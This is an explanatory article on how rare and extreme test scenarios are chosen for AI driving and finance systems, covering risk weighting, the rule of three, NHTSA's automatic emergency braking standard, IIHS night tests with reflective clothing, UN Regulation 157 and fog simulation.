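# How rare and extreme test scenarios are chosen for AI in driving and finance

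## What a test scenario is and why rare ones must be chosen

Scenario-based testing means checking a system on a chosen set of described situations instead of waiting to see how it performs in real use. Car makers, banks, trading firms and their regulators use it for artificial-intelligence (AI) systems that drive cars, approve loans or trade. Such a system may meet more situations than anyone can list, so a test covers only a small selection of them, and its result depends heavily on how the testers choose them.

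Many of the situations that matter most are edge cases, which are rare situations, or rare combinations of ordinary conditions, in which a system may fail. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of crash reports from August 2025 to March 2026, describes an example involving Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in US cities. An SUV entered a freeway, tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Cars often join freeways and go around other cars, but a tester who drew situations at random from ordinary traffic would very seldom draw this combination.

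Markets have edge cases too. On 20 April 2020, the main US oil futures contract for May delivery closed at minus $37.63 a barrel, because traders who still held it would have had to take delivery of oil when storage was nearly full. Software at Interactive Brokers, a large broker, could not handle negative prices, and some of its customers could not trade while their losses grew.

### Scenarios and the conditions they describe

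A test scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds over time. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence in plain language, such as "a truck cuts in ahead of the car". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 40 metres and a truck up to 30 km/h slower than the car. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter to a single value so that it can run on a track or in a simulator, for example with a gap of 12 metres, a truck 8 km/h slower and a wet road. In ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing driving tests, an otherwise concrete scenario with one value missing counts as logical.

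The same levels apply in finance. "A deep recession" is a functional scenario, but a bank can't compute its losses until someone specifies unemployment, house prices and interest rates for each quarter.

A logical scenario with ten parameters and ten possible values for each contains ten billion concrete scenarios, and a simulator that ran one every second would need more than 300 years to finish. So even a tester with a perfect list of functional scenarios has to choose which parameter values to test.

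Choosing scenarios for a driving system starts with its operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times) in which its makers intend it to operate. Within that domain, situations differ in exposure, which is how often they occur in real use, and in severity, which is how much harm results if the system fails in them. A situation with no exposure does not appear in the recorded data. Waymo notes in explaining its safety data that the cities where it operates have no significant snowfall. Neither its own crash figures nor the human figures beside them include snow, so even good figures are not evidence about driving in a snowstorm.

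### How a rare situation can carry most of the risk

Risk is a sum over all situations:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{s} \text{exposure}(s) \times \text{failure probability}(s) \times \text{severity}(s)$$

Three invented situations illustrate the sum. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars makes a million trips, and each trip falls into one of the rows below.

| Situation | Trips per million | Chance of failure | Expected failures | Cost of one failure (dollars) | Expected cost (dollars) |
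|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ordinary traffic | 950,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 2,000 | 19,000 |
| Heavy rain | 49,980 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Car coming the wrong way on a fast road | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The wrong-way car appears in 0.002% of trips but accounts for about 97% of the expected cost. A tester who draws 1,000 trips at random has a 98% chance of never seeing it.

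The tester can solve this by changing the test distribution, which is how often each situation appears in the test. If 500 of the 1,000 runs include the wrong-way car, the tester should see about 50 failures, enough for a fair estimate of the one-in-ten failure probability. But the failure rate of the whole test is now about 5%, while the real rate is under 17 failures per million trips. To estimate the real rate from the test, the tester has to weight each result by its exposure, as in importance sampling.

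Rarity alone does not make a situation important. If the wrong-way car turned up in 0.2 trips per million instead of 20, its expected cost would drop to 20,000 dollars, about the same as that of clear-day driving. Testers therefore need good estimates of exposure, which are hardest to get for the rarest situations.

Banks and trading firms usually describe the same problem using the distribution of their losses. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a stated small probability, such as 1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases that exceed value-at-risk. For example, over 1,000 trading days, a portfolio might lose 10 million dollars on its eleventh-worst day and 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 15, 17 and 82 million on the ten worse days. Its 1% value-at-risk is 10 million dollars, because it lost more than that on ten of the 1,000 days. Its expected shortfall is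 the average loss on those ten days, 20 million dollars.

If the worst day lost 382 million instead of 82 million, value-at-risk would stay at 10 million, because it depends only on how often losses pass the threshold, but expected shortfall would jump to 50 million. Expected shortfall therefore measures severity better, but a single day out of a thousand determines most of its value. If the record happens not to include that day, the estimate will be badly wrong and nothing in the data will show the error.

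### Why waiting for rare events does not work

A tester could in principle avoid choosing scenarios at all and simply run the system for a long time. How much would a long clean record prove? Suppose that the system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

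$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Under the resulting rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30, as a caution against reading too much into complication rates of zero. At n = 30, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is still about 0.3%, a failure rate that would be far too high for a car's brakes.

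In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take some 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

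Less severe outcomes are far easier to measure because they are more common. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same rule about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. Real fleets have since driven enough to measure such outcomes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo cars were involved in crashes serious enough for a police report at a rate 68% lower than human drivers.

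Waymo's mileage has only recently come near Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths, 275 million miles. The company counted over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French news report from that September, says this is still too few for the company to separate fatal crashes from the rest. Kalra and Paddock's figure also applies only if no one dies in those miles. *Data*, a Tucson.com article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit them. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the binomial formula that Kalra and Paddock use requires about 435 million miles.

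A more basic problem is that Waymo drove those miles in service, with the public in and around the cars, so the miles came too late to show whether the cars were safe to release. They also span many versions of the software. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, which is sensible for measuring the effect of the whole programme. But a strict use of the rule of three would restart the count with each version that drives differently.

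The rarity of dangerous events makes these systems harder to build as well as to test. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, which explains that dangerous events are so rare, among so many possible driving situations, that most available data contain very little information about them. To train a neural network, a program repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out how the network's parameters should change for each one, and makes a small correction based on the average. If only one example in a million is dangerous, almost every batch contains none, and the average is mostly noise as far as safety is concerned.

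Liu and Feng define the rarity r of an event as minus the base-10 logarithm of its probability, so a one-in-a-million event has r = 6. They compare the usual correction with one that uses only the dangerous examples, and prove that the variance of the usual one is at least 10^r times larger, which is a factor of a million for this event. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the correction on average, and that the typical size of a correction is the same for ordinary and dangerous examples. Liu and Feng expect the assumption about size to hold mainly at the start of training, so the factor is best read as a rough guide. The general problem, that rare events make the usual correction noisy, doesn't depend on the exact factor. It gets worse as a car gets safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from.

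Developers who want to train and test on dangerous events alone must first decide which events those are. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warned that collecting only crashes would not be enough, because near misses carry information too. They also distinguished the curse of rarity from the older "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of combinations as variables are added. Driving has both problems. Importance sampling helps with rarity, but its estimates can become very unstable as the number of variables grows, and most tests that use it have covered only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

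### Why market records hold so few crises

Thirty years of daily prices cover about 7,500 trading days, and losses exceed the 1% value-at-risk on 75 of them. These bad days come in clusters, with many in the autumn of 2008 and in March 2020. Because days within one crisis share the same cause, the 75 days may amount to only a handful of independent events.

Counting years or crises makes more sense. If a certain kind of crash has not happened in 30 years, and each year counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on its yearly probability. This means we cannot rule out that such a crash happens once every ten years on average.

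Lenders have the same problem. The United States went through six recessions between 1980 and 2020, two of them only a year apart. Even if all six are treated as independent, the 95% range for their long-run frequency runs from about one every three years to one every nineteen. A bank with ten million repayment histories from that period still has evidence from only six recessions, because borrowers lose their jobs at the same time. A taxi company can collect miles faster by running more cars at once, but lenders have only one economy to observe. Older data covers more crises, but they happened under different regulations, with different loan products and slower trading. Using that data introduces distribution shift, a change between the data that developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use.

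### Where scenarios come from

Recordings of normal traffic often contain only typical behaviour, and collecting more can be prohibitively expensive or intrusive, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. They instead modelled how road users make decisions, then used the model to estimate the probability of rare events and to produce new traffic situations. Testers in driving and finance draw their scenarios from four main sources. The first is lists, written by experts or regulators, of situations they think a system should handle. The second is records of past events, which testers can replay. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, to see whether its software would have avoided them. The third is a search for failures, in which testers vary the conditions in simulation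 until the system fails. The fourth is generative models, which learn patterns from recorded data and produce new situations that resemble it.

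## Braking for pedestrians at night: tests fixed in advance

Regulators often write test scenarios into law, so that every car maker knows the tests before designing the car. The United States did this for automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which sensors detect an imminent crash and software applies the brakes if the driver does not. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, issued an AEB standard called FMVSS No. 127. It applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds, and NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains the standard and the crash data behind it.

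### How NHTSA chose the tests

NHTSA worked mainly from crash records for 2019, because traffic in the pandemic years may not have been typical. That year, 6,272 pedestrians died on US roads, 4,069 of them after being hit by the front of a car or light truck. The table shows the light conditions for most of those fatal crashes, and the injuries from crashes of the same kind.

| Light | Deaths | Injuries | Injuries per death |
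|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 767 | 27,603 | 36 |
| Dark, with street lighting | 1,621 | 15,996 | 10 |
| Dark, without street lighting | 1,464 | 4,551 | 3 |

More pedestrians are injured in daylight than in darkness, but about three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The scenario a tester ranks first therefore depends on whether they count injuries or deaths. NHTSA requires braking tests in both conditions.

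In each pedestrian test, a car approaches a dummy on a track. An adult dummy may walk across the road from the right at 5 km/h, run across from the left at 8 km/h, stand in the car's path, or walk along the road ahead of it. A child dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles. The car's speed ranges from 10 km/h to a maximum that depends on the dummy's movement. For an adult crossing the road, the maximum is 60 km/h. The standard also fixes the point on the car's front that would hit the dummy if the car did not brake, either a quarter or halfway across.

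For the night tests, the light on the track must be no more than 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon. Testers run them once with low beams and again with high beams, using the adult dummy that crosses from the right, stands still or walks along the road. To pass, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching the dummy, so a car that slows from 60 km/h to 5 km/h before hitting it still fails.

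In another group of tests, the vehicle ahead is stationary, moving at 20 km/h or braking. If it is stationary, the car being tested must avoid contact from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too. The test begins five seconds before the cars would collide, a gap of 111 metres at 80 km/h. NHTSA also tests for false alarms, for example by driving the car over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. AEB must not add 0.25 g or more of braking there (g is the acceleration due to gravity).

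Most of these tests are logical scenarios, because they specify a range of speeds from which the tester can pick any value. A maker therefore can't pass by tuning the system for 40 km/h alone.

### What the tests leave out

NHTSA holds many other conditions constant. The track is dry, nearly level and free of debris, the air is between 0 and 40 °C, and the car's sensors are clean. Testers do not drive in rain, fog or smoke, or towards a low sun. After comments on its first draft, NHTSA stated that AEB has to work only in the conditions of the track tests. A car can therefore comply with the standard even if its AEB doesn't respond in fog, although fog and glare are known to impair cameras.

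The crash data partly support this choice. In 2019, 72% of fatal rear-end crashes involving light vehicles happened in clear weather and 14% under cloud. The remaining 14% happened in rain, snow, fog or unrecorded weather. The data give less support to NHTSA's decision to run the tests with a vehicle ahead only in daylight, because 787 of the 1,798 fatal rear-end crashes happened in the dark.

The tests also leave a gap at higher speeds. The crossing tests stop at 60 km/h (37 mph), but only 36% of the 4,069 pedestrian deaths happened on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or less. This comparison is rough, because drivers do not always travel at the limit and a car that brakes from a higher speed may still hit the pedestrian less hard. The standard requires pedestrian AEB to operate at speeds up to 73 km/h, but not to avoid a collision at the top of that range. Safety groups had asked for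 faster tests, and for tests with cyclists and wheelchair users. NHTSA limited the performance requirements to pedestrians until it has done more research on other road users.

### The deadline and the dispute over it

NHTSA expected most cars to meet the standard through better software and about 5% to need an additional radar. It gave car makers until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers a year longer. Car makers thought a rule against any contact was impractical and would cause more false braking, and they petitioned for changes in June 2024. In November, NHTSA granted some of their requests and corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian, but it kept the deadline.

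According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car makers' trade group, called the November decision "disastrous" and challenged the standard in court on 17 January 2025. Three days later the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA postponed the start of the November changes to 20 March. In February the court put the case on hold at the government's request.

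On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and the deadline for small manufacturers to September 2032. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the extension is still a proposal. The public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline applies unless NHTSA adopts the change.

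NHTSA proposed the delay mainly because AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in its preliminary tests of 2025 models. In 2024 the agency had cited 2019 and 2020 models that repeatedly avoided the dummy as evidence that the standard was achievable. It now worries that makers may be unable to certify some new cars, and so unable to sell them legally, according to the notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" in a statement reproduced in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

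### The same dummy in different clothes

NHTSA's pedestrian tests vary speed, light and movement, but they use dummies built to a fixed specification. Other testing organisations also use standard dummies. IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, usually tests with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of IIHS tested how a pedestrian's clothing affects braking. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing from the near or far side of the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk lamps were either off or set to provide 10 lux or 20 lux, the level the federal government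 recommends.

These choices give 24 combinations with low beams. Kidd and Spivey added two with high beams, both with the dummy in black and no street lighting. They ran each combination up to three times, stopping early when a car was clearly passing or failing, for 167 runs in total. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists each car's average reduction in speed by clothing. The results for low beams are below.

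| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
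| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An average of 0% means the car hit the dummy at full speed in every run. The Honda did this whenever the dummy wore the jacket or the strips, and the Mazda did it whenever the dummy wore the strips. The Subaru's only collision also involved the strips.

Comparing black clothes with and without strips is the most informative test, because only the strips differ. At 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% and the Honda by 39% for the dummy in plain black, but neither slowed when the strips were added. With low beams and no street lighting, the Honda did not slow for the dummy in plain black either. It had earned "advanced", one grade below the top, in an earlier IIHS night rating, so a good rating with the standard dummy did not ensure good performance in these conditions.

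### Why reflective strips could hide a person

Reflective strips on the wrists, knees and ankles help human drivers notice pedestrians because people readily recognise how joints move when someone walks, even when they can see only a few moving points of light.

Developers usually train a camera system's software on many labelled images of people, from which it learns which combinations of shape and brightness to classify as a pedestrian. A person in plain dark clothes appears as a faint but continuous figure. Reflective strips on clothing shine brightly in headlights, so the image may contain several separate bright bars. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated these bars as fragments instead of a complete human form. If the software doesn't classify them as a person, the system would not normally brake.

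This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because Kidd and Spivey measured how the cars braked and had no access to what the software detected. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that ignored the strips had radar, and a lack of radar alone does not explain the problem.

Three cars are enough to show that the problem exists, but not to estimate how common it is. If the three had been picked at random from all models on sale, two failures would give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the share of models with the problem. Kidd and Spivey did not claim to have a random sample and did no statistical tests. Repeating the runs helps establish how one car behaves but adds no information about other models.

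The reflective strips in these tests were also on black clothes, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow fabric, which might keep the outline of the body visible. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarises later tests by the motoring organisation AAA, which used high-visibility clothing of the kind that roadside assistance crews wear. At night, the effect of this clothing ranged from better avoidance in some systems to a complete loss of detection in others, so the problem isn't limited to strips on black clothes.

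### Testing a grid of possibilities

A regulator can build a parameter grid by dividing each parameter's range into steps and considering every combination, instead of listing separate tests. UN Regulation No. 157 uses this approach for cars that stay in a motorway lane without the driver steering or braking. WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted the regulation in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and raised the limit to 130 km/h in a 2022 amendment.

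One danger for such a car is a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. The regulation's guidance uses a grid of cases that vary the speeds of both vehicles, the gap between them and how fast the other vehicle moves sideways. In some of these cases a crash is unavoidable, such as when a much slower car swerves in two metres ahead, so the regulator needs a way to separate them from the rest. NHTSA could avoid this difficulty by choosing only tests that it believed a good car could pass.

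Regulation No. 157 does this with a model of a competent and careful human driver:

1. The clock starts when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Smaller movements count as ordinary wandering.
2. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the movement as a cut-in. It counts as dangerous if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
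3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared, and stays there.

If the model driver avoids the collision, the automated car has to avoid it too. If the model driver doesn't, the collision counts as unavoidable, and the automated car only has to reduce the harm.

The smallest gap that the model driver needs follows from these numbers. Let v be the closing speed in metres per second and a the full braking of 7.6. Assume that braking increases steadily during the 0.6 seconds and that the other vehicle holds its speed. For closing speeds above about 2.3 metres per second,

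$$d = 1.15\,v + \left(0.6\,v - 0.06\,a\right) + \frac{(v-0.3\,a)^2}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance the car closes before it starts to brake, the second is the distance while braking builds up, and the third is the distance under full braking. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 40 km/h, so v is 5.6. The three distances are 6.4, 2.9 and 0.7 metres, which total 10 metres. The car can therefore avoid a collision if the other vehicle cuts in 11 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 8 metres ahead. This calculation leaves out the stronger emergency braking that the regulation's model allows for once the other vehicle is fully in front, but at 8 metres that braking would come too late to help.

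Nearly two thirds of the 10 metres comes from the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, so the assumed reaction time strongly affects which crashes the regulation excuses. If the model driver reacted half a second faster, it would need a gap of only about 7 metres, and the automated car would have to handle the cut-in at 8 metres. A careful human might also notice that the next lane is blocked and slow down before anyone cuts in, but the model driver never does this.

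A grid makes it harder to design a car for a few known cases, because the car has to perform well across the whole range. But a grid covers only the parameters its designers included. A finer grid of distances and speeds would not have revealed the problem with reflective strips, because it would not vary the pedestrian's clothing.

WP.29 has also prepared a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which it scheduled for adoption in June 2026. It leaves much more of the choice of scenarios to the manufacturer, who has to derive them from the system's operational design domain and include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. The manufacturer then defends the selection in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Authorities audit the safety case and run their own tests, and the manufacturer has to keep reporting on safety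 once the cars are in use. This approach can cover situations that no regulator thought to list, but it depends heavily on how well auditors can spot what a manufacturer has left out.

### Why regulators still use fixed tests

Fixed tests are easier to repeat and to enforce. US law requires NHTSA to state its safety standards in objective terms. The agency therefore has to specify each test closely enough for a carmaker and a government laboratory to get the same result, and can't just order cars to brake for pedestrians whenever a good driver would. In the tests with a vehicle ahead, for instance, the car must stay within 1.6 km/h of its set speed and 0.3 metres of its path before the warning sounds.

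Precise test specifications matter because American car makers certify their own vehicles, without government approval before sale. If NHTSA later buys one and it hits the dummy, the maker can't easily argue that the test was unfair. Fixed tests also let buyers compare models. If one car were tested with a dummy in black and another with a dummy in white, buyers could learn little from the scores about which car was better.

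When tests are fixed in advance, carmakers may design for them and neglect everything else. In 2012, for example, IIHS began testing how well cars protect people when only the outer edge of the front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Makers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016, IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating.

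The evidence of such narrow design is weaker for pedestrian braking. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage it, but they did not examine how any maker developed its software. A system could fail to detect a pedestrian wearing reflective strips just because its training images contained few of them. Either way, passing the standard test is not good evidence that the system will recognise people who look different from the dummy.

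Regulators may also want makers to design for a test. IIHS found that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made almost no difference on dark roads. Its ratings now put more weight on night performance, and it reports that makers are working on the problem in response. In AAA's night-time tests, cars avoided the dummy in none of the runs in 2019 and in 60% of them in 2025. These results are consistent with the idea that makers improve what testers measure, but they don't prove that the ratings caused the improvement.

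Kidd and Spivey recommend that testers vary the dummy's clothing. Adding one reflective outfit would help, but makers could then design for that outfit too. US bank regulators have a similar problem when they publish the recession scenarios that banks must survive. NHTSA could treat clothing as it already treats speed, by defining a range of outfits and requiring a car to stop for any of them, without telling the maker which one the tester will use.

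## Fog, glare and dust: simulated tests and the Tesla investigation

NHTSA's braking tests leave out fog and low sun. The word "foggy" describes only a functional scenario. A fog test also has to specify how thick the fog is, so that two laboratories can produce the same conditions.

### How fog becomes a number

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They deflect some of the light coming from a car ahead, so that it never reaches the camera, and they deflect daylight from other directions into the lens. The farther away the car is, the more it fades into the grey of the fog. In 1924 the German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder described this with a law that testers still use:

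$$C(d) = C_0\,e^{-bd}$$

Here C₀ is the contrast between an object and its background without fog, C(d) is the contrast that remains at d metres, and b measures how dense the fog is. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining contrast.

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Setting the exponential to 0.05 gives bd ≈ 3, so visibility is about 3/b. (This is the same 3 as in the rule of three.) Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1,000 metres.

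A car travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, covers 26.8 metres if 1.5 seconds pass before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 26.7 metres, for a total of 53.5. If visibility is 100 metres, b is 0.03 per metre, and a stopped vehicle 53.5 metres away keeps about a fifth of its contrast. A system that needs more contrast than that to recognise the vehicle will recognise it too late to stop before hitting it.

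The table repeats this calculation for other speeds and for thinner and thicker fog.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Contrast left at 300 m visibility | At 100 m visibility | At 50 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 27.2 m | 76% | 44% | 20% |
| 40 mph | 53.5 m | 59% | 20% | 4% |
| 55 mph | 87.3 m | 42% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 70 mph | 128.5 m | 28% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Speed matters so much because an obstacle's contrast falls exponentially with distance. At 100 metres' visibility, a car at 70 mph has to recognise an obstacle from about 2.4 times as far away as a car at 40 mph does, with only a tenth of the contrast.

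The percentages are fractions of the object's original contrast with its background. A black van against a pale sky has far more contrast to begin with than a pedestrian in a grey coat on a grey road. A test that fixes the visibility but not the colour of the dummy therefore leaves much of the difficulty uncontrolled.

### Why glare and dust need different numbers

When the sun is low, its light scatters inside the lens and on the windscreen and spreads a bright veil over part of the image. If the veil is k times as bright as the background, contrast falls to 1/(1 + k) of what it was. A veil four times as bright as the background leaves a fifth of the contrast, as 53.5 metres of fog does in the example above. Unlike the loss from fog, this loss doesn't depend on distance, so a car 10 metres ahead loses the same share of its contrast as one 100 metres ahead.

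Where the sun's image falls on the sensor, the pixels reach their maximum value and record no detail. To reproduce glare, a tester has to set the sun's height, its angle to the road and the dirt on the glass. Visibility in metres is not a useful setting for glare, which can occur in clear air.

Dust follows roughly the same law as fog, but it often hangs in a plume with a sharp edge, so contrast depends on how much dust lies between the camera and the object. An object behind a plume 20 metres thick with b = 0.1 keeps about 14% of its contrast, even though the air on both sides of the plume is clear. The tester has to choose the plume's density, where it starts and how suddenly the car meets it.

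### Added fog, fog chambers and real weather

The cheapest way to produce a foggy test image is to take a clear one and add the fog by calculation. For each pixel,

$$I = J\,e^{-bd} + A\,(1 - e^{-bd})$$

where J is the brightness in the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. Take a dark coat with a brightness of 40, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a wall just behind it with a brightness of 120. In fog with a brightness of 200, at a distance that leaves a fifth of the contrast, the coat comes out at 168 and the wall at 184. The difference between them has shrunk from 80 to 16.

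Foggy Cityscapes, a 2018 dataset, made this method popular by adding fog of several densities to clear photographs of city streets. The method's great advantage is that only the fog changes between versions. The people and cars stay in the same places, so nobody has to label them again, and any drop in detection must come from the added fog. Testers can also step through a range of fog densities, as they do with speeds and gaps under UN Regulation No. 157.

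However, the calculation usually assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and lit by daylight. It doesn't account for a car's own headlights lighting up the fog in front of it at night, water on the lens, or other drivers slowing down.

A less obvious problem is that the formula also shrinks camera noise, the random variation in brightness that every photograph contains. Suppose the noise is about 4 levels. In the clear image, the difference of 80 between coat and wall is 20 times the noise. Real fog reduces the contrast before the light reaches the camera, and the camera then adds its usual noise, so the difference of 16 is only 4 times the noise. In the simulated image, the noise shrinks along with the contrast, so the ratio stays near 20. Software can then recover much of the detail by stretching the contrast, which works far less well in real fog. A tester can add noise after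 simulating the fog, but has to know the camera well to add the right amount.

A fog chamber avoids this problem. It is a tunnel or hall where nozzles spray fine droplets until an instrument measures the chosen visibility. The droplets, camera and noise are all real, and radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can be tested alongside the camera.

The main limit is space, since a 30-metre tunnel can't fit the example's distance of 53.5 metres. Because contrast depends only on b multiplied by d, the tester can halve the distance and double the fog's density: a dummy about 27 metres away at 50 metres' visibility has the same contrast as one 53.5 metres away at 100 metres' visibility. But the nearer dummy looks twice as large in the image, which makes it easier to recognise, unless the tester uses a half-size dummy. A short chamber also leaves a car little room to drive at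 speed, so it is better suited to testing what the sensors detect than how the car brakes.

Recordings made in real bad weather capture its effects together, including spray, dirty lenses and cautious drivers. ACDC, a dataset from 2021, contains about 4,000 images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These images are hard to label because objects in them are hard to see, so ACDC pairs each one with a picture of the same place in good conditions.

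Testers cannot choose the density of natural fog, though, and often don't measure it. The number of images can also be misleading, because thousands of frames from one foggy morning are not independent of one another, just as the bad days in one market crash are not.

Simulated fog is useful only if its results carry over to real fog. If one detector finds 80% of pedestrians in simulated fog but 60% in real fog, while another finds 75% and 68%, the simulation overstates the performance of both and ranks them in the wrong order. If the error were the same for every detector, the tester could still rank them correctly and adjust their scores. To learn which kind of error a simulation has, the tester needs to run the same detectors in simulated fog and in at least some real fog of known density. A sensible plan is to search many combinations of conditions cheaply in simulated fog, then check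 the worst of them in a chamber or on the road.

### Testing whether a system notices that it cannot see

In thick enough fog no camera can see far enough, so a tester can't reasonably expect the system to detect everything. The system can still detect that its view is poor, and then slow down or alert the driver. To test this, one practical definition of a poor view is one in which the system can't recognise a stopped car from beyond its own stopping distance. Stopping distance grows with speed, so the same fog may be harmless at 25 mph and dangerous at 70. For example, if a system needs a fifth of the original contrast and visibility drops to 50 metres, it can see about 27 metres ahead and has to slow to 25 mph.

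If the system relies on the driver to take over, the time of the warning matters more than anything else. A driver who takes t seconds to react, in a car at speed v that brakes at a, needs a warning at least

$$T = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same braking as before, this is 3 seconds at 40 mph and 4.1 seconds at 70 mph. A driver who has to look up from a phone may well take longer. If the reaction takes 3 seconds, the warning at 40 mph has to come 4.5 seconds ahead.

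The software also needs time. Suppose it takes two seconds to recognise fog and sound an alert, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 40 mph, the fog must then begin at least 89 metres before an obstacle for the car to stop in time. If a stopped car is 60 metres inside a fog bank, the alert will come too late, even if the software recognises the fog as quickly as its designers intended. Slowly thickening fog would never reveal this failure, so the test has to include sudden changes.

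Recognising a bad view is also hard, because if the cameras can't detect a stopped car, they produce an image without it, which may look much like an empty road. The software has to find other signs, such as lane markings that vanish a short distance ahead or a pale horizon. Adding radar can help, because its waves pass through fog with little loss. A radar echo where the cameras detect nothing strongly suggests that they are missing something.

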